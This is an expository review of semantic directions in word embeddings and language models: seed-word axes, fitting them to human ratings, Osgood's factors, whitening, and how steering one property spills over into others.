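| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 | none |
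| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67 | states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47 | cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Indoors or outdoors | sports 0.65 | clothing 0.32, professions −0.13 |
| Weight | none | animals 0.07 |
| Cost | none | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

Gender and danger account for 12 of the 32 successes. Among the other 40 combinations, exactly half succeeded.

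Seed words can fail even when the embeddings contain the information. In GloVe, the projections order animals quite well by size (0.67) but hardly at all by weight (0.07). Since big animals are nearly always heavy, the size direction would rank animals by weight about as well as it ranks them by size, but the weight seeds didn't produce a direction that good. If *light* was one of those seeds, it may have caused the problem, since it also refers to lamps and colours.

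The successes don't depend on a few obvious cases like whales and mice. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten objects with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 successful combinations, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but the raters also agreed less about the objects that remained. Subtracting one end of the scale from the other was essential, since projecting onto the words at one end alone gave a median correlation of 0.06. Contextual models did no better than GloVe, with a median of 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo.

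### How seeds go wrong

Erk and Apidianaki examined the size scores of 13 animals. People ranked them, from smallest to largest, as bee, ant, butterfly, goldfish, hamster, chipmunk, bird, crow, dog, monkey, seal, mammoth and whale. The seed-based direction put the bee above the dog, and the ant above the seal and just below the whale. It ordered 49 of the 78 possible pairs correctly, and 15 of the 29 mistakes involved the bee or the ant.

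The seeds ranked the chipmunk, the hamster and the monkey smallest. *Little* and *tiny* often express affection, so the direction may partly measure how cute an animal is. The mammoth's score was far too high even for such a large animal, and Erk and Apidianaki suggest this is because *mammoth* is also an adjective meaning huge. Neu, Dillon and Erk point out in *Rating-based property axes* that the frequency of the seed words and the assumptions of the researcher who picks them can also distort a direction. They add that researchers rarely compare one set of seeds with another.

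Three words at each end is also a small sample. Taking all nine differences adds no evidence, because any three pairs that use all six words give the same average direction. Grand and colleagues report that a single difference had an average cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight. Much of that similarity comes from shared words, because four of the other eight differences contain one of the same two seeds. If all six vectors had equal length and were equally similar to each other, so that the seeds had no common direction, the cosine would still be 4/√88, or 0.43.

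If we work back from 0.533 under similar assumptions, two differences with no word in common have a cosine of about 0.13. By the formula given earlier for noisy pairs, a direction computed from three such pairs has a cosine of about 0.56 with the direction the pairs share. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that many of these directions contain a lot of noise.

### Checking seeds before using them

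Researchers have proposed several ways to detect bad seeds without human ratings. In 2021, Maria Antoniak and David Mimno introduced a measure called coherence. Erk and Apidianaki describe it as projecting the whole vocabulary onto the direction and checking how far apart the two groups of seeds lie. If the seeds are good, the two groups should sit near opposite ends, with most other words between them.

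This check is biased in the seeds' favour because they helped define the direction. If three of six unrelated unit vectors in 300 dimensions are labelled positive and the other three negative, they project to about 0.41 and −0.41 on their own direction, while the projections of other random unit vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.06. Even meaningless seeds would therefore look well separated, so a coherence score needs to be compared with the scores of random seed sets.

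Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, avoid the problem by leaving out each seed in turn. They build the direction from the remaining seeds and check whether the missing one falls nearer its own end. Unrelated seeds would pass about half the time. Their 723 directions have an average of 9.6 adjectives at each end, because directions built from single words depend too much on the choice of words. For BERT, they also looked for sentences that bring out the contrast between words like *big* and *small*, which have similar vectors because they fit many of the same sentences.

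Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston compared such measures in *Forging Better Axes*, first posted in 2023. Their own measure, PairDir, is based on how parallel the difference vectors are. Their main finding was that it "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy", as quoted in *Evaluate anchor sets in defining semantic directions*, the manual page for a text2map tool that computes PairDir. Boutyline and Johnston applied it to pairs that a researcher had matched by hand. The tool can also pair every word in one list with every word in the other, but this will give higher scores for the reason given above. With three words at each end, half of the comparisons are between differences that share a word. Sociologists are still developing such measures, and *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes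 another.

All these checks test whether the seeds agree with each other, so seeds meant to measure size would pass even if they all measured cuteness instead. The results also don't depend on which objects a researcher wants to score, so they can't explain why the same seeds for size work for animals but fail for cities. Explaining that requires outside information about the objects.

### Fitting a direction to human ratings

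Erk and Apidianaki take that information from people. They use Grand and colleagues' ratings to help find the direction, and test it on objects whose ratings they held back. Let wᵢ be the vector of object i and yᵢ its average human rating. They look for a direction f on which the scores are a straight-line function of the ratings, by minimizing

J_ratings = Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²

where the constants c and b convert ratings into scores. If people give *dolphin* 2.1 for danger and *tiger* 4.9, the two dot products should come close to 2.1c + b and 4.9c + b.

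Fitting a direction to the ratings alone works badly. In GloVe, it ordered 54% of pairs correctly by the measure explained below, compared with 64% for a direction built from seed words. Erk and Apidianaki attribute this to the number of dimensions. With about 40 training objects and 300 numbers to adjust, many directions fit the ratings exactly, but most are useless for new objects. To confirm this, they shuffled the ratings among the objects, so that a hamster might get a whale's size rating, and still found a perfect fit every time.

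That can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings-only direction for formality still scored just 53%, even with about 1,000 training words to fit the same 300 numbers. The problem may be the loss. If c and b can take any value, then setting c, b and all of f to zero gives a perfect loss of zero, whatever the ratings are.

Adding the seeds gives the fit something to hold on to. Erk and Apidianaki do this in two ways. In one, the seed words join the training data as if people had rated them, with *huge* slightly above the highest real rating and *tiny* slightly below the lowest. In the other, a second term penalizes directions that point away from the seed-based direction d:

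J = α J_ratings + (1 − α)(1 − cos(d, f))

Small values of α worked best (0.02 to 0.05 for GloVe). Their strongest method uses the seeds in both ways at once.

### Results, and a measure that favours fitting

Holding back a fifth of 50 objects leaves ten for testing, which form only 45 pairs. Erk and Apidianaki therefore use extended pairwise accuracy, which also compares each test object with each of the 40 training objects, adding 400 pairs. For example, if *tiger* and *butterfly* were in the training data and *cat* was not, the direction should place *cat* between them.

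They also applied the method to the complexity and formality of single words. People had rated over 1,100 words for each property. They used five paraphrase pairs per property as seeds, such as *work*/*employment* and *further*/*subsequently* for complexity, instead of antonyms. The table gives extended accuracy in percent.

| Property and model | Seeds only | Ratings only | Ratings and seed words | Ratings and seed direction | Ratings and both |
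|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GloVe | 64 | 54 | 53 | 65 | 80 |
| Objects, BERT | 64 | 51 | 52 | 66 | 71 |
| Objects, RoBERTa | 57 | 51 | 51 | 60 | 69 |
| Complexity, GloVe | 74 | 59 | 57 | 76 | 72 |
| Complexity, BERT | 69 | 52 | 52 | 71 | 72 |
| Complexity, RoBERTa | 74 | 51 | 51 | 71 | 73 |
| Formality, GloVe | 73 | 53 | 37 | 68 | 69 |
| Formality, BERT | 64 | 52 | 51 | 64 | 69 |
| Formality, RoBERTa | 67 | 53 | 53 | 66 | 71 |

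For objects, the full combination beat the seeds in every model, and the gains were largest where the seeds did worst. Accuracy rose from 46% to 83% for states by cost and from 48% to 79% for animals by intelligence. It rose less for animals by danger, from 70% to 84%, and stayed at 87% for names by gender. The average gain was 27.3 points in the fifth of combinations with the worst seeds and 1.7 points in the fifth with the best.

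These gains are partly an effect of the measure. About 90% of the comparisons involve a training object, and fitting can place training objects exactly where people put them. Suppose it does, and places every new object in the middle of the scale. A new object is then in the wrong order with a training object only when the training object lies between the middle and the new object's true position, which happens a quarter of the time on average. So 75% of those comparisons are correct without any information about the new objects. If the order among new objects is random, extended accuracy is about 72%, slightly above the results for BERT and RoBERTa. Erk and Apidianaki checked that the extended measure agrees closely with the ordinary one, but they used seed-based directions, which have no training objects.

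Their second measure, the mean squared error of the predicted ratings, is also a reason for caution. They had rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of one, so always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. For objects, the full combination had a median error of 0.7 in GloVe, 2.0 in BERT and 1.9 in RoBERTa, so only the GloVe version did better than predicting the average. The seeds alone had errors above 1,000, even though Erk and Apidianaki had converted their scores to the raters' scale by linear regression on the training objects. Errors that large are hard to explain, since such a conversion should seldom do much worse than predicting the average.

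*Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (Neu, Dillon and Erk, 2025) reports both kinds of accuracy for the object data, using a GloVe model trained on Wikipedia and news.

| Method | New objects only | Including training objects |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Erk and Apidianaki's combination | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Ranking loss, no seeds | 70.3% | 79.7% |

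Ratings add about 7 points on objects not used in the fit. This is half the improvement shown by the extended measure, but it is still useful.

The last row comes from a new loss that considers only the order of the ratings. For every pair in which people rated object j above object i, it adds

max(0, m − wⱼ · f + wᵢ · f)

so the penalty disappears once j scores higher than i by at least the margin m. Setting f to zero no longer helps, because every pair then costs m. This probably explains why the ranking loss works without seeds and the earlier one doesn't. *Rating-based property axes* compares the two on ratings of 1,200 nouns for six aspects of being alive or active, such as the ability to think and the likelihood of moving. Without seeds, the ranking loss reached an average correlation of 0.789 with the ratings of nouns it had not been fitted to. The earlier loss reached 0.05.

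### The bee, the ant and the sweatshirt

For the 13 animals, which Erk and Apidianaki had kept out of the training data, the fitted direction orders 64 of the 78 pairs correctly, compared with 49 for the seeds. The bee moves from seventh smallest to second smallest, and the ant from eleventh to sixth, though the ant is still wrongly ranked as bigger than the hamster. Most of the improvement comes from better scores for these two insects, since ten of the 15 fewer mistakes are in pairs that include one of them.

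Fitting worked less well in Erk and Apidianaki's other worked example, which ranks clothes by the wealth they suggest. The seed direction rated tights far too high. Fitting corrected this but also moved the sweatshirt, which people had ranked last of 21 garments, up to eighth. Overall, the seed direction ordered 166 of the 210 pairs correctly (79%) and the fitted direction 153 (73%). This is a single split of the data, and across all their splits the extended accuracy for the same property rose from 62% to 82%. Still, the example shows that fitting can make the ranking of new objects worse even when it improves extended accuracy.

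Fitting made little difference for style, and with GloVe it lowered accuracy for both complexity and formality. Five paraphrase pairs did better alone than with hundreds of ratings added. Erk and Apidianaki attribute this to the seeds already working well. The accuracy measure may also contribute. A direction of 300 numbers can match 40 ratings exactly but not 1,000, so a fitted direction gains less of an advantage from the training words. With GloVe, the seeds scored 74% against 65% for word frequency on complexity, and 73% against 63% on formality. BERT's formality direction scored 64%, barely above frequency. These scores are for ranking unrelated words, which is harder than ranking the paraphrases that Lyu and colleagues scored with their seven-pair directions.

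### What a fitted direction is evidence of

Grand and colleagues fixed their directions before comparing them with any ratings. When such a direction ranks animals correctly, the order must come from the text GloVe was trained on, because the only human input was the choice of six words. A fitted direction also depends on people's ratings of animals. Its accuracy on new animals still shows that GloVe contains information about size, since otherwise the fit would not carry over to them, but it doesn't show that this information lies along the line from *small* to *big*. The fitted direction may instead reflect other traits that go with size, such as being a mammal or living in the sea.

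Erk and Apidianaki answer that a seed-based direction isn't a clean view of the embeddings either. When it places an ant close to a whale in size, that reflects the seeds rather than what the embeddings contain. Ratings have errors too (people put the bee below the ant), and combining the two sources should reduce the noise in each. This argument is good where the errors are independent, but weaker for errors that both sources share. Here both sources depend on the seed words, because Grand and colleagues used them to label the ends of the raters' scale. Ratings can also be biased in ways that averaging won't remove. Erk and Apidianaki accept this for social science, where the biases of crowd workers may be what is being studied, and recommend their method for questions about shared knowledge of objects.

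Seed words sometimes work better than human ratings. Neu and colleagues studied why English allows "the frozen lake" but not "the played child". Linguists have proposed that verbs for deliberate actions tend not to work in this construction, while verbs for events with a natural endpoint do. People find it hard to rate isolated verbs for such abstract properties. Directions built from seed words predicted the acceptability of 138 verbs much better than human ratings of the two properties did, and adding the ratings to the seeds did not clearly improve the predictions.

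The comparison is not quite fair, because Neu and colleagues kept or dropped each seed depending on whether it improved the fit to the same acceptability data. Their final seeds for deliberate action were *think*, *you*, *he*, *she* and *causally*, with *affected* at the opposite end, and they dropped *intentional* and *volition*. Choosing seeds this way is also a kind of fitting, even though the result looks like an ordinary seed-based direction.

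Ratings are safer to use only to test a direction, rather than to fit it, when the claim is about what a model learned from text. Grand and colleagues used ratings this way, and Kozlowski and colleagues do the same with survey ratings and large language models. Fitting a direction to ratings is worth trying to estimate the size or danger of objects that nobody has rated, provided that accuracy is measured on pairs in which neither object was used in the fitting.

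## How directions for different properties relate in large models

A size direction that partly measures cuteness is one example of a wider pattern, because people associate many properties with each other. They tend to think of soft things as kind and strong things as big. If a model has learned these associations from text, the angle between its directions for softness and kindness should be less than 90 degrees. Psychologists measured the same associations with questionnaires long before language models existed, so we can compare the angles with their results.

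### Three factors behind dozens of scales

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, a method Osgood called the semantic differential. For example, people might rate whether *dictator* is closer to *smooth* or to *rough*. Ratings on different scales were strongly correlated, and factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated scores with a few underlying ones, repeatedly produced the same three factors. Evaluation runs from bad to good and accounts for the most variation. Potency runs from weak to strong, and activity from passive to active. Later surveys found these factors in dozens of cultures. Emotion researchers use the closely related dimensions of valence (how pleasant something is), dominance and arousal, as *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) explains.

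In a sociological study, *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) built directions in word embeddings from antonym pairs such as *rich* and *poor*, and used the angle between two directions to measure how closely a culture connects two distinctions. They trained the embeddings on American books from each decade of the twentieth century. The directions for affluence and status connected two groups that were otherwise further apart: education, cultivated taste and morality in one, and employment and ownership in the other. This arrangement hardly changed over the century, except that education became tightly linked to affluence.

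In an earlier version of the study, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) checked such directions against a survey in which 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, such as steak and first names, by gender, class and race. In an embedding trained on Google News, the gender scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the gender ratings.

They also warned that three factors can't summarise a whole embedding space. The gender direction accounted for 0.57% of the variance among all the word vectors, and the best possible single direction for only 3.65%. This doesn't contradict Osgood, whose factors summarise how people answer a few dozen questions about words. Word vectors have to capture many other differences, such as that between a weekday and a musical instrument, and few of these would show up on a scale from good to bad. A fair comparison would use a model's scores on the same questions.

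### Twenty-eight scales in Gemma 3

Kozlowski and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with the 1, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. They used the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for its input before the first layer changes them. At this stage, a word has the same vector in every sentence.

The human ratings came from a survey by Boutyline and Johnston of 1,750 Americans, who rated 360 words. Each word received about 24 ratings on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues kept 28 scales and the 301 words that the models store as a single token. For each scale, they took the difference vectors of ten antonym pairs, scaled each to length one, averaged them, and scored each word by its cosine with the average. The correlation between scores and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across scales. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families showed similar but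 somewhat weaker patterns.

The 28 scales form 378 pairs. For each pair, Kozlowski and colleagues compared the cosine between the two directions in the 12-billion-parameter model with the correlation between the two scales in the survey. Many cosines were below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. These are small (a cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees), but they followed the human survey correlations closely, with a correlation of 0.76 across the pairs.

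The real overlap may be larger than these cosines suggest, because noise in the seed pairs makes directions look more independent than they are. By the formula given earlier, if each pair's leftover is three times as long as the shared part, a ten-pair direction has a cosine of 0.73 with the true one. If the true directions for two properties had a cosine of 0.4, their ten-pair estimates would have a cosine of about 0.21.

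Kozlowski and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the 28 scores for each of 301 words. The first three components accounted for between 40 and 55% of the variance. If the scores were unrelated, each component would account for 3.6%, or about 11% for three. With only 301 words, chance correlations would raise that to about 16%. The table shows the components.

| Component | In the survey | In Gemma 3 |
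|---|---|---|
| First | bad–good, sick–healthy | bad–good |
| Second | *lazy* and *soft* against *sword* and *army* | blank–colorful, bland–savory |
| Third | *tornado* and *puppies* against *chair* and *box* | excited–calm, fast–slow |

Evaluation carries over clearly and activity roughly. Gemma's second component looks more like vividness than strength, and Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy".

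The high share of variance may have a duller cause as well. The correlation between two sets of scores depends on how the words are spread, not only on the angle between the directions. For projections onto directions f and g, it is

corr(f, g) = fᵀΣg / √(fᵀΣf · gᵀΣg)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Take an invented space with two axes, in which the words have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet their scores have a correlation of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, because both mostly reflect the first axis. Real embeddings are uneven in this way too, so directions made from random word pairs might also seem to reduce to a few components. Kozlowski and colleagues don't report that baseline. It would not explain the correlation of 0.76, though, since random directions have no reason to overlap in the same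 places as human ratings.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All these comparisons assume that a property corresponds to a direction, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, in which models represent some features that way. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, since a failure with one feature or model is little evidence about others.

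*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims that people call the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that all the difference vectors for a concept are parallel, so that *queen* minus *king* points the same way as *woman* minus *man*. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. The paper proves that the three claims can be unified by choosing a suitable way to measure angles.

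Their proof concerns the last step of a model, where it multiplies the vector λ(x) for the text so far by a vector γ(y) for each possible next word:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Training affects these dot products but doesn't fix the angles between the word vectors. Suppose λ is (2, 3) and two difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles. Their dot products with λ are 2 and 3. A change of coordinates can turn the difference vectors into (1, 0) and (1, 1) and λ into (2, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, so the model's predictions are the same, but the cosine between the difference vectors has risen from 0 to 0.71. An ordinary cosine between two directions therefore has no guaranteed meaning.

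Park and colleagues look for a measure of angle that makes "causally separable" concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are, as the words *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* show. To estimate the measure, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one separable concept tells us nothing about its value on the other. This leads them to replace the ordinary dot product with

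⟨f, g⟩ = fᵀΣ⁻¹g

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the vectors γ(y). Multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then using ordinary dot products gives the same result. This is whitening, the operation that equalizes the variance in all directions.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, each pair's difference vector aligned with the average of the others much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. One of the 26 was a direction from frequent to infrequent words, with pairs such as *bad* and *terrible*. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used almost the same pair, *bad* and *horrible*, to represent intensity, so finding that a set of pairs shares a direction doesn't establish what to call that direction.

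After whitening, most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, but whitening has this effect on almost any set of directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same transformation to words for joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions, and they become nearly perpendicular. The same happens with groups of random words such as *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*, and with concepts in a matrix of random, untrained word vectors.

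Overlaps that remain after whitening may be more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), whitening left most of 28 contrasts between eight European languages nearly perpendicular, and the remaining overlaps followed known relationships between the languages. Whitening can also help find features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that, without whitening, a sparse autoencoder found no coherent features in a model's output word vectors.

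### Why whitening lowered agreement with people

When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation between scores and human ratings fell by about 20%. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would become 0.4.

The invented two-axis space shows how this can happen. Its first axis, where words vary most, represents general goodness. The kindness direction is (3, 1) and the beauty direction is (3, −1), so their cosine is 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, the standard deviation along that axis, making the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Whitening also changes words' scores. *Sunset*, at (3, −0.5), is very pleasant but not specifically kind, while *apology*, at (0, 1), is neutral but leans towards kindness.

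| Kindness score | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| *sunset* | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| *apology* | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The second ranking may be better for finding acts of kindness. But people answering a questionnaire tend to call pleasant things kind, so the first ranking should agree better with their answers. Kozlowski and colleagues explain the loss this way. Their explanation also shows where the assumption behind whitening is weak. A person can be kind and ugly, but kindness and beauty don't vary independently across the words of a language.

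Another possible cause is that whitening enlarges the directions in which words vary least, which makes the scores noisier if those directions contain mostly noise. Ren and colleagues found that whitening lowered the scores of five embedding models on ordinary tasks, where shared approval is unlikely to be the main issue. Shrinking only the good–bad direction would show how much of the 20% comes from each cause.

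### The same scales inside Llama

Token embeddings are only a model's input, and researchers who steer models usually work on the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, therefore repeated the analysis inside Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, with all 360 words and 32 scales. They put each word into four prompts, including a request to define it, and averaged the model's vectors over all the tokens in each prompt and then over the prompts. The rest of the prompt adds a similar component to every word's vector, and subtracting one antonym's vector from the other's removes most of that component from the directions. They used layer 8 of the smaller model and layer 40 of the larger one because preliminary tests had shown a clear structure there, so results might be weaker at an arbitrary layer.

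The correlations with human ratings ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8 across scales and were slightly higher in the smaller model. The cosines between directions again closely followed the correlations between scales in the survey.

The first three components of the words' scores held more than 70% of the variance. Part of that could come from the uneven spread of the words, as in the example above, so Kozlowski and Boutyline also ran a stricter test on the 32 direction vectors themselves, without the words. Three components held more than 45% of the variance in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model, compared with about 9% if the directions were perpendicular.

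The first three components can hold these shares of the variance even when no two directions are nearly parallel. If all 32 directions had the same length and every pair had a cosine of c, the first three components would hold (3 + 29c)/32 of the variance, which is 33% for c = 0.26 and 45% for c = 0.39.

In both models, the first component corresponds to evaluation, as it does in the survey. The second and third components match the survey's less closely when compared individually. Kozlowski and Boutyline found a close match only after rotating each set of three components to get the best fit, which is a more lenient comparison. The evidence that models share people's good–bad dimension is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share potency and activity.

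### Steering one property and moving another

The overlaps between directions also affect a model's answers. In one example, Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma 3 whether it associates *winter* more with *kind* or with *cruel*. They supplied the beginning of an answer and recorded the probabilities of the two words, rescaled to sum to 1. They averaged the result over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the two words. They then added the direction from *ugly* to *beautiful* to the vector for *winter*, scaling the direction to 0.35 times the vector's length. After restoring the vector's original length, they asked the same questions again. The kindness rating for *winter* rose, although they had only moved the vector towards *beautiful*.

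The first part of this effect is simple arithmetic. Let w be the word's vector, f the direction added and g another direction, with f and g scaled to length one. Before the length is restored,

(w + α‖w‖f) · g = w · g + α‖w‖ cos(f, g)

so the word's projection onto g has to move in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. With α = 0.35 and a cosine of 0.3, it moves by about a tenth of the word's length. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the answers will change accordingly, because all the model's layers come between the token embedding and the answer. But they did. Across pairs of scales, the spillover grew steadily with the cosine. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points. The two larger models had smaller spillovers that also followed the cosine.

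Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the middle layers instead. In one example they asked whether the model associates *piano* more with *soft* or *hard*. They added the beauty direction at both occurrences of *piano* in the prompt, scaled to 0.33 times the length of the vector already there, and didn't change the position where the model chooses its answer. The steering therefore couldn't directly push the model towards the output word *soft*, and had to work by changing how the model represented the piano. Moving *piano* towards *beautiful* still made *soft* more likely.

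They repeated this with all 360 words and every combination of two different scales, steering once in each direction, for about 714,000 steered prompts per model. The cosine between two directions again predicted both the sign and size of the spillover.

Spillovers were much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but steering also moved the intended property about ten times less in the 70B model. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the difference to the 70B model's resistance to steering, so it does not show that larger models keep properties further apart. The measured size of a spillover also depends on the unit. In Qwen3 1.7B, many spillovers seemed to be near zero when measured as changes in probability, because the model already gave one answer a probability close to 1. Doubling a probability of 0.01, for example, adds only one percentage point. When they measured the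 change in log-odds instead, the cluster of effects near zero disappeared.

Park and colleagues had reported much cleaner steering in Llama 2. After the words "Long live the", adding their gender vector changed the most likely next word from *king* to *queen*, but the relative probability of *king* and *King* stayed the same. These results are compatible with the spillovers, because gender and capitalisation, unlike kindness and beauty, have little to do with each other in English. Park and colleagues also intervened at the last step, using the vector Σ⁻¹g instead of the gender direction g. Adding Σ⁻¹g affects another concept in proportion to the whitened dot product between g and that concept's direction, which is close to zero for most pairs of concepts.

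### Human associations or a shared good/bad component

Kozlowski and his coauthors take the overlaps as a faithful record of how people connect ideas. A lack of room doesn't force properties to overlap, since the number of linear features a model can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Overlap may even be useful. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that overlapping representations let a network generalise from one case to related ones.

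The other possibility is that the seed words contaminate each direction, mixing a good/bad component with the intended property. The match between cosines and survey correlations can't show which possibility is correct, because people's ratings also contain a good/bad component, so contaminated directions would overlap for many of the same pairs of properties.

The correlations between scores and ratings don't show whether a direction is specific to one property either. Suppose that people's ratings of kindness and goodness have a correlation of 0.8, and that a supposed kindness direction measures only goodness, with a correlation of 0.7 with the goodness ratings. We would still expect it to have a correlation of about 0.56 with the kindness ratings, which is well within the range found in Gemma 3.

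A more telling test would subtract the good–bad part from the kindness direction, subtract whatever the goodness ratings predict from the kindness ratings, and check whether the remainders still agree. Neither the 2025 study nor the 2026 one reports this. We know that the directions as a group contain more than goodness, because Gemma's second and third components separate *spicy* from *plain* and *rapid* from *calm*, but that doesn't tell us how much of the kindness direction reflects kindness rather than goodness.

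Directions built from antonym pairs probably contain more of the good/bad component than those built from paraphrase pairs. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares the two kinds of seed. *Kind*, *beautiful* and *wise* are all better things to be than their opposites, so each difference vector includes a step from bad to good, which averaging can't remove. Paraphrases such as *father* and *dad* hardly differ in this way. Some paraphrases do, such as *thrifty* and *stingy*, but a researcher can leave such pairs out when looking for a formality direction, though not when looking for a kindness direction.

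Directions built from antonyms for different properties don't always overlap strongly, however. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a study that uses a language model's internal vectors to control a robot's face, builds directions for valence, arousal and dominance from words at opposite poles. The absolute cosine between any two of these directions was at most 0.194 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.158 in Llama-3.2-3B. Emotion researchers chose these three dimensions to be distinct, so low overlap is easier to get here than for kindness and beauty.

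For some properties, carefully chosen antonyms could cancel the good/bad component. *Soft* minus *hard* probably contains softness plus some goodness, s + g. In *flabby* minus *firm*, the soft end is the worse one, so the difference is roughly s − g. Averaging equal numbers of both kinds of pair would leave s. If the resulting direction still overlapped with kindness, the good/bad component of the seed pairs could not be the reason, which would strengthen the case for a real association in the model.

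## Averaging compared with trained probes and other methods

Averaging is the simplest way to turn labelled texts into a direction. Other methods find the line along which the differences between paired embeddings vary most, train a classifier, keep several directions instead of one, or pick a direction from a ready-made dictionary. Researchers compare these methods on detection, where a direction has to score texts with a property above texts without it, and on steering, where adding the direction to the model's internal vectors has to bring the property into the model's output. Some directions that are excellent for detection are nearly useless for steering.

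### The alternatives

One alternative to averaging the difference vectors is to take their first principal component. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that first subtracts the average difference. If every difference runs the same way, say from casual to formal, this subtraction removes the shared component that averaging keeps. Swapping the two members in a random half of the pairs avoids the problem, because the average is then close to zero.

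Even then, the component measures whatever varies most among the pairs. In Niu and Carpuat's paraphrases, that was a mixture of formality and British or American usage. The average, by contrast, keeps every consistent difference, including the unwanted ones, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out.

Logistic regression trains a classifier that gives each coordinate a weight, and together the weights form a direction. This direction can separate the two groups better than the one found by averaging, because training uses every text rather than only the centres of the groups, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains.

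A subspace keeps several directions, usually the strongest components of the differences, and describes a text by several numbers instead of one. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions from a large amount of unlabelled text, and researchers use labels only to decide which direction represents the property.

### When a classifier picks a different direction

The average and the classifier give different directions when texts vary a lot along an irrelevant direction that isn't perpendicular to the property's direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this case. In an invented two-dimensional example, formality adds (2, 0) to a text's vector, and each unit of length adds (1, 1).

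| Length | Casual text | Formal text |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (short) | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 0 (medium) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 (long) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

The average difference is (2, 0), the true formality direction. But a text's projection onto it is its first coordinate, which length also affects, so the long casual text scores 2 and the short formal one scores 0.

A classifier does better than the average by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives every casual text a score of 0 and every formal text a score of 2. Its direction, (1, −1), is 45 degrees from the true one. The classifier's advantage matters when comparing unrelated texts, but it disappears when the texts have the same length, because the average also ranks every row of the table correctly.

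The average is better for steering here. Adding the average, (2, 0), to the medium casual text gives the medium formal text. Adding the classifier's weights, (1, −1), gives a text that is formal but one unit shorter, since (1, −1) equals (2, 0) minus (1, 1). These weights compensate for length, so steering with them also changes length.

Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe uses the average difference d as its direction. To classify new texts of the same kind as the training texts, it replaces d with

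Σ⁻¹d

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the texts around their own group's average. If length has a variance of 4 in the example and each coordinate also has random noise with a variance of 1, this correction turns (2, 0) into a multiple of (5, −4), which is nearly the classifier's direction. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, the corrected direction and the one from logistic regression coincide.

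Seven seed pairs are too few for either the correction or the classifier. Fourteen texts can't determine the covariance of 1,024 coordinates, and countless directions will separate the two groups of texts perfectly, much as countless directions fitted the human ratings of 40 objects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when the groups are separable and there are fewer texts than coordinates, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups as the penalty on large weights vanishes. That direction depends on the few texts nearest the boundary.

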